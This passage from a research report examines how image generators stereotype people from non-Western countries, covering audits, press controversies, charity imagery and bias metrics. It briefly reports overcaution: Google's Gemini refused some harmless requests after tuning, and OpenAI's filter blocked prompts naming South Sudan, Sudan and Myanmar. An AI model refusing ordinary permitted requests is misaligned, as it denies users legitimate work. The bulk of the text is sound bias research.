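Overall, the raters found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures, and considered about half of those demeaning. Four of the 13 prompts invited stereotypes by asking for something "typical" or "traditional", but this can't be the whole explanation, because birthday parties had the most stereotypes and that prompt used neither word. Western countries were stereotyped too, with shamrocks and leprechaun hats in the pictures of Irish birthdays.

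The raters also disagreed a great deal. Their average agreement across all questions, where 0 again means chance-level agreement, ranged from −0.06 in Nigeria to 0.53 in Pakistan. Agreement on whether a picture contained a stereotype was 0.11 in Mexico and −0.35 in Nigeria. Gemini often returned suspiciously similar pictures for similar prompts made close together, even for different users. The researchers suspected that it was reusing earlier work, in which case three pictures of a prompt were not three separate samples.

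The study partly supports the Indian result. It shows that overdone traditional dress was not limited to Stable Diffusion 2.1 or to pictures of India. The complaint from Pakistan is especially relevant because Pakistani dress overlaps with India's. Five groups raised the problem in open discussion, so this finding depends less on the ratings than the 75% figure does. But none of the 13 prompts specified clothes, so the study can't show whether Gemini would have put an Indian woman in a suit if asked.

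The closest test of whether these depictions persisted came from Uganda. When the prompt named the capital, Kampala, the pictures still showed rural places and poorer people, much as adding "South Bombay" had made little difference in 2023. Because Kampala is a capital city, an unfamiliar name is a less likely explanation there than it was for South Bombay. One participant objected that a Ugandan house need not be a grass-thatched hut in 2025.

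The Ugandan raters judged 60% of their pictures demeaning, and one feared that such images would put tourists off. The Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but considered none of them demeaning. They said these were idealised images that Switzerland itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

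## Public controversies and attempted corrections, 2023 to 2026

Complaints like those from the Ugandan and Pakistani groups had reached the general press two years earlier, after publishers, reporters and charities publicly used image generators. These cases are weaker evidence than the audits, because most involve few pictures, or prompts chosen to make a point. But some companies explained themselves in response, which they rarely did after the audits.

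### Barbies from 194 countries

On 7 July 2023, two weeks before the Barbie film opened, BuzzFeed published Midjourney images of a Barbie for each of 194 countries. Koh collected the complaints in *A list of AI-generated Barbies from 'every country' gets blasted on Twitter*. The German doll wore something like an SS uniform, the South Sudanese doll carried a gun, and the Thai and Tajik dolls were blonde. Some Middle Eastern dolls wore a *ghutra*, a man's headdress. One critic pointed out that the Vietnamese doll was not wearing the traditional *áo dài*, and that her collar crossed right over left, as people dress the dead in much of East Asia. According to Middle East Eye's *Barbie*, an article on the reaction in the Arab world, the Lebanese doll stood in rubble, which reminded some readers of the 2020 explosion that destroyed much of Beirut.

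BuzzFeed had introduced the pictures with a warning that they revealed biases and stereotypes in AI models, but this did little to placate readers. It replaced the South Sudanese picture, telling Middle East Eye that the original did not meet its editorial standards, and later took down the whole article. The warning resembled the notice that Indian participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues suggested a few months later.

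One picture per country isn't enough to show how often Midjourney would give a South Sudanese doll a weapon. The word "Barbie" also makes the pictures hard to interpret, since the Thai doll's blonde hair may have come from Barbie rather than from associations with Thai people. Mattel has sold its own dolls of the world since 1980, and its Mexican one came with a ruffled pink dress, a chihuahua and a passport. A generator trained on photographs of these dolls could have learned to put a Barbie in costume whenever a country is named. The headdress and the collar are better evidence of a fault, because they would be wrong on any woman from those countries.

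### Sarees, bindis and turbans from Meta AI

In April 2024 the reporter Mia Sato asked Meta's image generator on Instagram for couples and friends of different races, using prompts such as "Asian man and white wife". The Verge's *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man* (2024) describes dozens of attempts, nearly all of which produced two Asian people. "South Asian man with Caucasian wife" worked once, but the same prompt then produced two South Asians. The South Asian women wore what looked like bindis (forehead marks) and sarees, which Sato had not requested. "Asian woman" always produced a light-skinned woman who looked East Asian. One bride wore a mixture of a Chinese *qipao* and a Japanese kimono, which is cultural misappropriation as this report uses the term.

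Meta did not answer Sato's questions. The next day the generator returned error messages for "Asian man in suit" and similar prompts, as well as for "Latino man in suit" and "African American man in suit". The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reports that simple prompts such as "Asian man" were working again within the hour, but prompts for mixed couples still produced two Asian people. CNN had similar trouble, including with prompts for Black women with white husbands. Thorbecke's *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* reports that Meta referred CNN to a blog post from the previous September, in which the company said that it was taking steps to reduce bias and that users' feedback would help.

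The couples look like a general failure to keep two descriptions apart, like getting a blue car after asking for a red one. That wouldn't explain the bindis and sarees, because no prompt mentioned clothes. Pew Research Center's *Religious clothing and personal appearance* (2021) found that 84% of Hindu women in India wear a bindi, along with 18% of Muslim, 22% of Christian and 29% of Sikh women. Weighted by religion, that is about 70% of Indian women, so a bindi in a picture of a woman in India is unsurprising. But Sato's prompts didn't place the couple in India, and a South Asian woman with a white husband could easily live in Chicago.

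Meta AI greatly overrepresented turbans in its images of Indian men. In May 2024, shortly after it became available in India, TechCrunch generated more than 50 images with it for *Meta AI is obsessed with turbans when generating images of Indian men*. The prompts covered various jobs and activities, and roughly three to four in every five Indian men in the images wore a turban. TechRadar's *Generative AI bias may be far worse than we thought* compared this with the 2011 census, in which Sikhs made up about 3.4% of Delhi's population. They made up 1.7% of India's population, according to PTC News' *Census 2011 data based on religious Population released finally* (2015).

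Pew asked only Sikhs about turbans and found that 69% of Sikh men wear one. Since Sikhs are 1.7% of the population, turbaned Sikhs make up about 1.2% of Indian men (0.017 × 0.69). Many Hindu men also wear turbans, especially in Rajasthan and at weddings, but the census did not record this. Even with ten turbaned men of other religions for every turbaned Sikh, the total would be only about 13%. TechCrunch estimated that at most one man in 15 in Delhi wears a turban. No plausible correction would bring the share close to 60 or 80%, so this case doesn't depend on how carefully TechCrunch sampled its pictures.

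TechCrunch also found that Meta's image generator depicted an Indian house as an old-fashioned building with bright colours and wooden columns. Meta replied that the technology was new, might not always return what the company intended, and was improving with each update. Meta did not say whether it was working on the depiction of turbans.

### Black doctors and white children

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist then at Oxford, and two colleagues ran a more deliberate test in global health, a field with its own debate about imagery. They tried to reverse the "white saviour" image, in which a white doctor or volunteer helps suffering Black children. They asked Midjourney 5.1, released that May, for images of Black African doctors or traditional healers caring for poor and sick white children. They described the results that August in a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health*, which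 the Ethox Centre at Oxford summarises.

An NPR report, Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), describes an experiment in which Midjourney could produce Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but hardly ever in the same picture. In more than 350 pictures of doctors, the children were almost always Black. Of 152 pictures of traditional healers, 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints. Only one picture in the experiment showed a Black figure caring for a white child, and the child wore several beaded necklaces. Alenichev told NPR that it was not a rigorous study, and Midjourney did not respond to NPR's questions.

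The results support the researchers' complaint about who is shown suffering better than their complaint about "white saviour" images. The doctors were white in about 22 of the 350 pictures (6%), so Midjourney usually did make the doctor Black, as requested, and strictly "white saviour" pictures were uncommon. However, the prompts could not change the skin colour of the person suffering. The researchers also tried scenes such as "HIV patient receiving care", and 148 of 150 patients were Black. About two-thirds of people with HIV live in Africa, so most patients in a representative set would be Black, but fewer than 99%.

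As with the "suits" pictures, the researchers had no control to show whether the generator would have handled other unusual combinations better. The results for "doctors help children in Africa" are easier to interpret because the prompt asked for nothing unusual, yet some of the images added giraffes and elephants. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one in which the elephant seems to be the doctor. The paper traces the animals to films such as *The Lion King* and to tourist advertising, and notes that Delta Air Lines once used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes. It also describes "autoexoticism", in which local people perform the stereotype because visitors pay for it. The Maharajah and "Incredible India" are similar cases.

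Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, had more success with the same generator. When he asked for an "elegant African man on the runway", Midjourney gave him people in tattered clothes. He then supplied about 40 pictures of his own, some of them edited, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows. Midjourney could then produce elderly Africans in splendid fabrics on a catwalk. The model could evidently draw such people, but it was difficult to get them with words alone. His method is of little use to someone who types a sentence and takes the first result.

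### Human zoos and machine-written captions

Alenichev's group later reversed the test, asking Midjourney to caption pictures. From the 1870s until well into the twentieth century, exhibitions in Europe and the United States displayed colonised people, often in mock villages. For *‘We can see a savage’* (2025), Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues uploaded 100 photographs of these "human zoos" to Midjourney 6 and collected more than 3,800 captions. They checked the captions for five kinds of harm, and one caption could contain several.

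| Harm | What the researchers looked for | Share of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Missing or mislabelling a culture, or overlooking violence | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Blanket terms such as "tribal" or "traditional" | 41.6% |
| Othering | Describing people as strange, primitive or violent | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Calling adults children, or describing them as playing | 26.8% |
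| Dehumanisation | Comparing people to animals or objects | 11.1% |

The problems in the lower rows are more serious. A caption that compares a person to an animal is offensive on any reading, and about one in nine captions did something like this. The figures in the first two rows depend on a strict standard that counts "two women walking" as erasure if the women are performing a ceremony. A human cataloguer who did not know the ceremony might write the same thing. Every photograph came from a human zoo, so the percentages have no baseline. Captions for colonial photographs of white settlers, or for recent photographs of the same peoples, would show how much of the language came from the staging.

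The study is about captioning, so it is only indirect evidence about generated pictures. It is relevant because developers now use vision-language models to write training captions, as the Lens team did. If a captioning model describes the people in a photograph from *The People of India* as "primitive", a generator trained on that photograph and caption will learn to connect the word with their dress and faces. Nobody has shown that this happened with any particular generator, and the Lens team did not use Midjourney's captioning tool.

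### Charity pictures before and after generators

Critics faulted aid organisations for using such pictures long before the organisations could generate them. They use the term "poverty porn" for images that present suffering people mainly to raise pity and money. A study in *The Lancet Global Health* in January 2023 examined roughly 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations, some from as early as 2015, and found African people shown out of context and many vulnerable-looking Black children. The following month, the journal's editors promised new guidelines on images.

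By then some organisations were already trying image generators. The World Health Organization's tobacco campaign circulated a picture of a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". A spokesperson confirmed to NPR that this picture and companion pictures of children of various ethnicities were made with Midjourney. The organisation said it had wanted to avoid exposing real children to tobacco or stigmatising them, and agreed that generated images can spread stereotypes.

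Generating an image of a child has a real advantage over photographing one, because no real child has to consent, is humiliated by the image, or can be identified by an abuser. But a stereotype still harms the group it depicts, whether or not the child exists. Working without real children also removes a check on the stereotype, since a photographer who visits a village sometimes finds the children laughing.

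The practice had spread by October 2025, when the *Guardian* reported on Alenichev's collection of hundreds of AI images used by aid agencies. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) found scores of AI-generated images under "poverty" on the stock sites Adobe Stock and Freepik. One caption in the *Guardian*'s report described Asian children swimming in a river full of waste. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, notes that the sites clearly label the pictures as AI. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, blamed customer demand and compared trying to resist it to drying the ocean. Customers do choose the pictures, but demand is at best a partial explanation because Freepik decides which pictures to sell and in what order to show them.

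The United Nations removed a video with AI-generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence after the *Guardian* asked about it. Plan International, a children's charity, had used AI-generated girls in a campaign video and told the newspaper that this protected the privacy and dignity of real girls. The charity had since adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children.

The only count so far comes from University of East Anglia researchers, who examined 171 generated images from 17 charities. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) reports that 51 of them depicted poverty, 35 the environment and 32 human rights. The researchers call poverty "overwhelmingly dominant", which overstates a share of 30%. More than one image in ten carried no indication that it was generated. Charities that use such images to get attention may find that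 much of it goes to the use of AI. Of the social media comments the researchers collected, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of using AI, 122 about the quality of the images and 80 about the cause itself.

Alenichev does not accept that human photographers would solve the problem. Sadki (2026) reports his argument that photographers in global health have worked like a "generative engine" for decades, reproducing familiar scenes of suffering from written briefs. He asked why, if charities should publish their prompts, they should not publish the briefs too. His argument resembles Alloula's point that photographers in the postcard studios knew what the picture had to show before the model arrived.

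### When generated pictures become training data

Pictures on stock sites, along with their captions, can end up in the training data of later generators. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's generator, Firefly, were AI-generated pictures from Adobe's stock library, including some made with Midjourney. The photographer Robert Kneschke has since estimated that users uploaded 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, a total that the site's photographs took 20 years to reach. Adobe disputes his numbers.

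The effect depends on how much of the next training set is generated. In the earlier invented example of guidance, 60% of the training pictures of an "Indian woman" showed sarees, but 93% of the generated ones did. If 5% of the next training set is generated, its share of sarees rises from 60% to about 62% (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 93). If half is generated, the share rises to about 77%, and guidance then exaggerates that too. A small share of generated images does little harm in one round, but the share is already well past small for "poverty" on Freepik, where PetaPixel's search found only AI images.

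Experiments on training models with generated data have had mixed results. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that when each model was trained on the output of the one before, rare cases disappeared first. Critics of exoticism want to keep such cases, for example the Indian woman in a trouser suit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that quality did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the original real data instead of replacing it, which is closer to what happens on the web. Neither paper measured stereotypes, and a training set could keep all its old photographs of Indian accountants while added generated images made holy men a growing majority.

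### What went wrong with Gemini

The most famous attempt at correction failed publicly in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for German soldiers of 1943 and received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for Vikings and America's founding fathers had similar results. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in a post called *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless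 requests. Raghavan wrote that a prompt for a specific kind of person, or for people in a particular cultural or historical setting, should get an accurate result. Google brought back pictures of people that August with a newer generator, Imagen 3, at first only for some paying users.

Google's account was unusually frank for a company, and it shows why the remedy would not help with pictures of India. The tuning was meant for prompts that leave ethnicity open. A prompt for "an Indian man" specifies it, so by Google's own rule the tuning should not apply, and the man would still be shown in a turban. Variety of faces is also separate from variety of dress, so a set of four Indian men could have four skin tones and still all wear turbans outside a temple.

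Adding variety could increase the number of exotic pictures. Suppose a generator shows "a software engineer" in an office and a shirt, but shows "an Indian software engineer" in a saree or a turban nine times in ten. If the system is then changed to make one engineer in four Indian, about 22% of all its engineers will be in sarees or turbans, up from almost none. The remedy has to account for what Indian engineers wear and which prompts are about the present.

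Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024), by Alenichev and two colleagues, compares Gemini's pictures of soldiers with older pictures from Midjourney 5.2. Of 100 pictures for the prompt "British slave trader", 96 showed Black people, mostly men posed like chief executives and wearing chains as jewellery. For "British slave owner", the figure was 81. "British Empire colonizes Africa" produced Black colonisers and Black Africans, accompanied by an elephant, cheerfully waving the British flag together.

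The results look alike, but they probably had different causes. Midjourney's 96 out of 100 shows little variety, and nothing suggests that it was tuned to add any. More likely, the word "slave" led the generator to depict Black people, and it gave the trader the same appearance, much as Meta AI made the white wife Asian. Either fault would mislead someone illustrating a book on slavery. A developer could reduce Gemini's fault by turning off the tuning for historical prompts, but that would not fix Midjourney's.

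### Retraining on pictures that communities choose

Another approach changes what the generator has learned. For *SCoFT* (Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) first asked people from China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria to choose pictures that represented their own cultures well. The pictures covered subjects such as food, clothing, buildings, and religion and festivals, and people from each culture wrote the captions. The resulting collection, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), is tiny compared with LAION-5B, with at most a few hundred pictures per country.

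They then continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion on these pictures. Repeating the original training method with so few examples tends to make a network memorise them, and every Indian street starts to look like one of the same few photographs. SCoFT therefore adds a penalty for memorising. It also compares the generated picture with the real one using features detected by a separate vision network, such as shapes and materials, so that the generator learns what kind of building belongs in the scene without copying each window.

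The self-contrastive part uses the generator's own clichés as examples of what to avoid. For each picture that a community member has chosen, the researchers estimate how far away each part of the scene is, and have the original generator make a new picture with the same layout. The two pictures then differ mainly in cultural detail. During training, the network's attempt should end up closer to the chosen picture than to the cliché. In its basic form, the penalty is

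penalty = max(*d*₊ − *d*₋ + *m*, 0)

where *d*₊ is the distance from the attempt to the chosen picture, *d*₋ the distance to the cliché, and *m* a safety margin. If an attempt is 0.6 from the chosen picture and 0.3 from the cliché, with a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. Once the distances are 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is negative, the penalty is zero, and training on that pair stops pushing.

In the test, 51 people from the five countries ranked pictures from the original Stable Diffusion and from retrained versions. They judged how well each picture fitted its description and represented their culture, and how stereotyped or offensive it was. Plain retraining on CCUB did better than the original, and the full SCoFT method did better still. Because CCUB is so small, this suggests that a developer can make a visible difference without billions of new photographs.

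The evidence has other limits. Only about ten people per country judged the pictures, and they only ranked them against each other, so the top-ranked picture may still be poor. The method also assumes that moving away from the original generator's version is always an improvement. If that version draped a saree correctly, the penalty would push against that too, unless the chosen picture counteracted it. A few hundred pictures labelled "India" also have to represent Kerala, Punjab and Manipur together, and the version of India they show depends on who chooses them. The Pakistani participants who argued over stray cats and whitewashed streets would have chosen very different sets. Even with an improved ranking, a user who asks for an Indian woman in a suit may not get one.

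Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues doubt that corrected datasets can offer more than temporary comfort, because the millions of older images and the inequality behind them remain. They would prefer to support local photographers. But that is slow, and a Nigerian business that needs an advertisement this week might reasonably want an image generator trained on corrected data.

### What developers have said since

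Developers now discuss this kind of bias more openly, but they focus mostly on the demographics of the people shown. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's built-in image generator in March 2025, its safety document reported tests of how much gender, race and skin tone varied when prompts left the person's identity open. OpenAI said the new system did better than DALL-E 3 but that problems remained. Such tests would have detected the lack of women in Midjourney's pictures of Indian people, but not the prevalence of turbans.

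Google promoted Nano Banana Pro, its Gemini image generator of November 2025, partly on the model's world knowledge and its ability to draw on Google Search. This could well help with a subject such as the Baitul Mukarram mosque, whose appearance the generator can look up. It is less clearly a remedy for exoticism, because a generator can depict sarees accurately and still include them too often. Google DeepMind's *Going PLACES* collection is a more direct attempt to find out what local users object to.

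## Measuring stereotyped dress and settings at scale, 2024 to 2026

Focus groups can show what people dislike in pictures of their own country, but a developer can't run one for every country each time a model changes. From 2024, researchers tried to turn the same complaints into scores covering many countries. They had to decide in advance what to count and rely on a person or another model to recognise it.

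### From a list of stereotypes to a ratio

In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) began with SeeGULL, an existing list of written stereotypes about nationalities that contained 1,994 different attributes. Many of these, such as "attractive", are hard to identify in a picture, so three annotators rated how visible each attribute was. The researchers kept the 385 that all three considered visible, including "sombrero" and "poor". The resulting list has 63 visible stereotypes for Australians, 34 for Indians, and only one each for about 30 nationalities.

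The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, to make 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities, with prompts such as "a photo of an Indian person". Annotators saw each picture without its nationality, next to a mixture of attributes. Half were listed stereotypes of that nationality, and half were visible attributes picked at random. The annotators marked the ones they could see and drew a box around the evidence. The score for each nationality is a ratio:

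stereotypical tendency = share of stereotypes marked as present / share of random attributes marked as present

The random attributes are a control for how often annotators mark something that has no link to the country. On average, stereotypes were about three times as likely to appear as random attributes. For Indians, annotators marked about 15% of the stereotypes and 1% of the random attributes, a ratio of 12 before rounding.

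The ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, though, and 15 pictures per nationality is a small sample. "Nepali" and "Nepal" appear as separate entries in the results, with ratios of 5.9 and 0.6. Ireland (9.6) and Norway (9.1) rank as more stereotyped than Bangladesh (7.4), although annotators marked 26% of the stereotypes for Bangladeshis, 9% for Norwegians and 6% for the Irish. The plain percentages are probably a better guide than the ratios.

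The stereotypes that annotators most often saw in pictures of Indians were "dark", "brown" and "religious". An accurate picture of an Indian person could easily be labelled "dark" and "brown", so India's score only partly reflects caricature. The result for Bangladeshis is more worrying, because annotators thought about half of the pictures of them looked "poor".

Jha and colleagues also tried replacing the annotators with image-captioning software. Its captions for pictures of Indians mentioned cows and elephants, which were not necessarily in the pictures. If the captioning software has learned the same stereotypes as the generator, its captions will include exotic details that are not there.

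Their last test was closer to the complaint that sarees remain after a user asks for something else. They added a listed stereotype to some prompts ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and an unlisted attribute to others ("a rich Bangladeshi person"), then used the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings to compare both sets of pictures with those from the plain prompt. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain pictures were closer to the stereotyped set. They call this "stereotypical pull" and say it is stronger for poorer parts of the world.

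The figures support a slightly different conclusion, that Bangladesh stood out because changing the description of a person made less difference to the picture. The plain pictures of Bangladeshis scored 0.95 for similarity with the stereotyped set and 0.92 with the unstereotyped set. The gap was wider for Americans, whose scores were 0.88 and 0.84. The stereotyped and unstereotyped pictures of Bangladeshis also looked alike, with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for Americans.

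### One person, eight activities

In October 2025, Ghosh and colleagues published a follow-up to their Indian focus groups, testing whether exotic features still appeared when the depicted activity changed.

The researchers compared 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each prompt had the form "Person from X country doing Y activity", for example "Person from Libya getting groceries". The activities were being at home, being at work, cooking, getting groceries, hiking, and playing tennis, golf or soccer. The researchers generated 25 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion, for a total of 3,200. They also made baseline pictures from the prompt "Person from X country".

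They then turned the pictures into CLIP embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity between each picture and its country's baseline. A low score means the activity changed the picture a lot. Ghosh and colleagues took a high score as a sign that the same outfit appeared whatever the person was doing. In their example, the picture of an American hiker differed from the American baseline in both clothes and background, and scored 0.37. The picture for Papua New Guinea differed from its baseline only in background, and scored 0.91.

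| Country | Average similarity to baseline | Country | Average similarity to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 0.88 | Bangladesh | 0.71 |
| Sudan | 0.81 | India | 0.70 |
| Libya | 0.77 | Venezuela | 0.70 |
| Indonesia | 0.76 | Honduras | 0.68 |
| Tunisia | 0.76 | Colombia | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.74 | Australia | 0.42 |
| Egypt | 0.73 | United Kingdom | 0.42 |
| Ethiopia | 0.72 | United States | 0.36 |

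The three Western countries averaged 0.40 and the other 13 averaged 0.74, with no overlap between the groups. India was towards the lower end of the 13. The published paper identifies the generator only as Stable Diffusion and leaves model details to a longer online version, so it is unclear from the paper which generation was tested.

The images were consistent with the scores. They showed Mexicans cooking and playing soccer in sombreros, Sudanese people in white robes and turbans across activities, and Papua New Guineans shirtless with painted faces even on a plane. Americans and Britons were dressed for the activity, in polo shirts for golf and office clothes for work.

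The Egyptian pictures are harder to interpret. In the preprint, Ghosh and colleagues described Egyptians cooking and flying while wearing the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, but in the published text they called the headgear a turban. Some Egyptian men wear turbans today, whereas a nemes would place the whole country in antiquity, so the fault is more serious if the pictures show a nemes. The preprint also mentions a score for "clubbing", which is not on the list of activities in either version. The published text omits that score but reports the same averages.

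Adding the word "Indigenous" to the American and Australian prompts produced much the same pattern as naming one of the 13 countries. The people in the images wore feathers, ornaments or other traditional dress for every activity, not only in the earlier test with caps. In images of work, Indigenous people handled sticks in what looked like the countryside, while other Americans and Australians sat at desks. Australians socialised in a flat, while Indigenous Australians socialised on the ground outdoors. A prompt about Parliament showed Americans in an official chamber and Indigenous Americans around a fire.

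These comparisons keep the country the same, so a general lack of training pictures from distant countries can't explain the difference. The evidence is less exact than for the 13 countries because Ghosh and colleagues judged the Indigenous pictures by eye, as they did their Indian examples of caste, religion and region, and didn't report similarity scores or the number of headdresses in each set of 25.

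### What the similarity score mixes together

A CLIP embedding summarises a whole picture, so the score combines clothes with background, pose, lighting and face. Ghosh and colleagues looked for pictures that scored low only because similar clothes came in different colours, and found none. That check doesn't cover the opposite error, in which pictures of people in different clothes score high because everything else in them is alike.

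The score also depends on how varied the baseline pictures are. Suppose, using invented figures, that pictures of "a person from the USA" have an average similarity of 0.45 to one another, and pictures of "a person from India" 0.80. If adding activities lowers the American score by 0.09, to 0.36, and the Indian score by 0.10, to 0.70, the generator has responded to the activities about equally in both cases, and the difference between the countries comes from flattening. Flattening is also a fault, but its remedy may differ from the remedy for a generator that still draws a saree when asked for a suit. Real baseline figures would be easy to calculate, and the flattening that Ghosh and Caliskan found in 2023 suggests that they would matter.

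The study also omits the score for two unrelated pictures. If such pairs typically scored 0.35, an American score of 0.36 would imply that the pictures of Americans had almost nothing in common with their own baseline, which is hard to believe when both sets show people. Jha and colleagues also compared CLIP embeddings of people, and their scores for Americans ran from 0.80 to 0.88. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of CLIP, but their scores are too far apart to be on the same scale. India's 0.70, treated as a sign of sameness in the first study, would have indicated unusual variety in the study by Jha and colleagues.

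Ghosh and colleagues argue that measuring similarity with CLIP introduces no additional bias because Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP. This is a weak argument, since the similarity score will not detect a bias it shares with the generator. If CLIP was trained on very few pictures of Papua New Guineans, it might give them all similar embeddings whatever they wore. Moreover, Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, while the similarity score uses its image encoder.

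Still, the gap between 0.40 and 0.74 is large, and the printed pictures are consistent with it. The scores are reasonable evidence that pictures of people from the 13 countries changed less, but they can't establish that clothes were the reason. They also can't establish that the Western pictures were accurate, and some of those showed British people cooking at home in chefs' hats.

### Counting traditional clothes

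Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, took a more direct approach, counting the clothes shown in generated pictures of people of 206 nationalities. The revised version covers DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025). The prompts asked for a couple cooking at home, a group drinking coffee in a coffee shop, a group jogging, a group playing soccer in a park, or a person working from home on a laptop. Each generator made one picture for every activity and nationality, 2,060 in all. OpenAI's safety system blocked prompts about South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar, so those countries are missing.

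Alsudais labelled a picture "traditional" if at least one person in it seemed to wear traditional clothes, including clothes from a neighbouring country. Overall, 28.4% of the pictures met this definition. The share was highest for the Middle East and North Africa (70.4%), followed by South Asia (65.0%). South Asia has only about eight countries, so its figure is based on roughly 80 pictures, ten of which show Indians.

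Gemini, the newer generator, produced fewer of these pictures overall than DALL-E 3, 25.7% compared with 31.1%, but concentrated them more in certain regions. Alsudais measured the association between region and traditional clothes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.37 for DALL-E 3 and 0.50 for Gemini. A developer who looked only at the overall share would miss this growing gap between regions.

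Activities are harder to compare because a picture counts as showing traditional clothes if even one person in it wears them. Traditional clothes appeared in 42.5% of the coffee-shop pictures and 12.1% of the pictures of people working from home, but the number of people in the pictures could explain most of that difference. If each person independently had a 10% chance of wearing traditional clothes, a picture of five people would count 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

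Alsudais separately counted clothes that were impractical for jogging or soccer, because traditional clothes are not a mistake in themselves. Impractical clothes are better evidence of a fault because they conflict with the activity in the prompt. They appeared in 13.6% of DALL-E 3's sports pictures and 18.2% of Gemini's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Business suits also counted as impractical, so not all of these pictures show a cultural stereotype.

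Alsudais then used the labelled pictures to test three models that scored how well each picture matched its prompt: CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, a vision-language model. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothes. With scores multiplied by 100, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 80.0 for these pictures and 74.4 for the rest, and CLIP averaged 33.5 and 32.8. Pictures of people jogging or playing soccer also scored higher when their clothes were impractical for the activity. When Alsudais removed the country from the prompt, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to pictures without traditional clothes, while CLIP still gave slightly higher scores to pictures with them.

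Most of the traditional clothes were in pictures of a few regions, so the two groups of pictures differ by country as well as by dress. Comparing two pictures of Omani joggers, one in a robe and one in shorts, would isolate the effect of dress. Even so, the reversal suggests that the judges treat traditional clothes as evidence of nationality. A robe does make an Omani easier to identify, but using such scores to choose pictures would still favour clichés, as with the CLIP scores that Hall, Bell and colleagues tested.

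### Which countries look poor

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how poor or run-down generated settings look. The study used four models released between 2022 and 2024 (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev) to make 160,000 pictures of ten ordinary things, including a house, a car, a stove and a plate of food, in 16 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each picture for affluence, from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxurious), and for maintenance, from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent).

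Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average affluence score of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They also scored lower for maintenance, at 3.34 compared with 4.30. A dirt or gravel road appeared in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved road. Dense buildings filled the background in 57% of the Indian pictures and 17% of the Emirati ones.

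Some of this gap is accurate, because most Indians are much poorer than most Japanese people. Basu and colleagues therefore also measured how widely the pictures of each country were spread across the possible answers to a question. If *H* is the entropy of the answers and *n* is the number of possible answers, then

diversity = (exp(*H*) − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Like the Vendi score, exp(*H*) is an effective number of different kinds. If half of a country's pictures are rated 2 for affluence and half are rated 3, exp(*H*) is 2, and the diversity is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. Diversity ranges from 0, when all of a country's pictures have the same rating, to 1, when they are spread equally across all five levels.

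The average for affluence was only 0.36, and India and Japan had the least socio-economic variety. India's low variety is stronger evidence of a fault than its low average, because images of a country with both slums and luxury flats should vary widely, whatever its average income.

Images of some rich countries also lacked variety. When the researchers combined affluence and maintenance with the variety of objects and backgrounds, India came last, but Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were also near the bottom, while Egypt, Colombia, Turkey and Spain were near the top. This does not necessarily contradict the Western advantage that Ghosh and colleagues found, because the studies measured different things. A generator can draw nearly the same American kitchen 250 times and still dress Americans differently for different activities, such as tennis.

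Newer models were no more varied. The diversity score for the objects themselves fell from 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.40 in version 3.5. FLUX.1-dev made almost everything look prosperous and well kept, with an average affluence score of 3.82 and a diversity score for maintenance of only 0.15. It had largely replaced one narrow range of pictures with another, though anyone who tested only for poverty would count this as progress.

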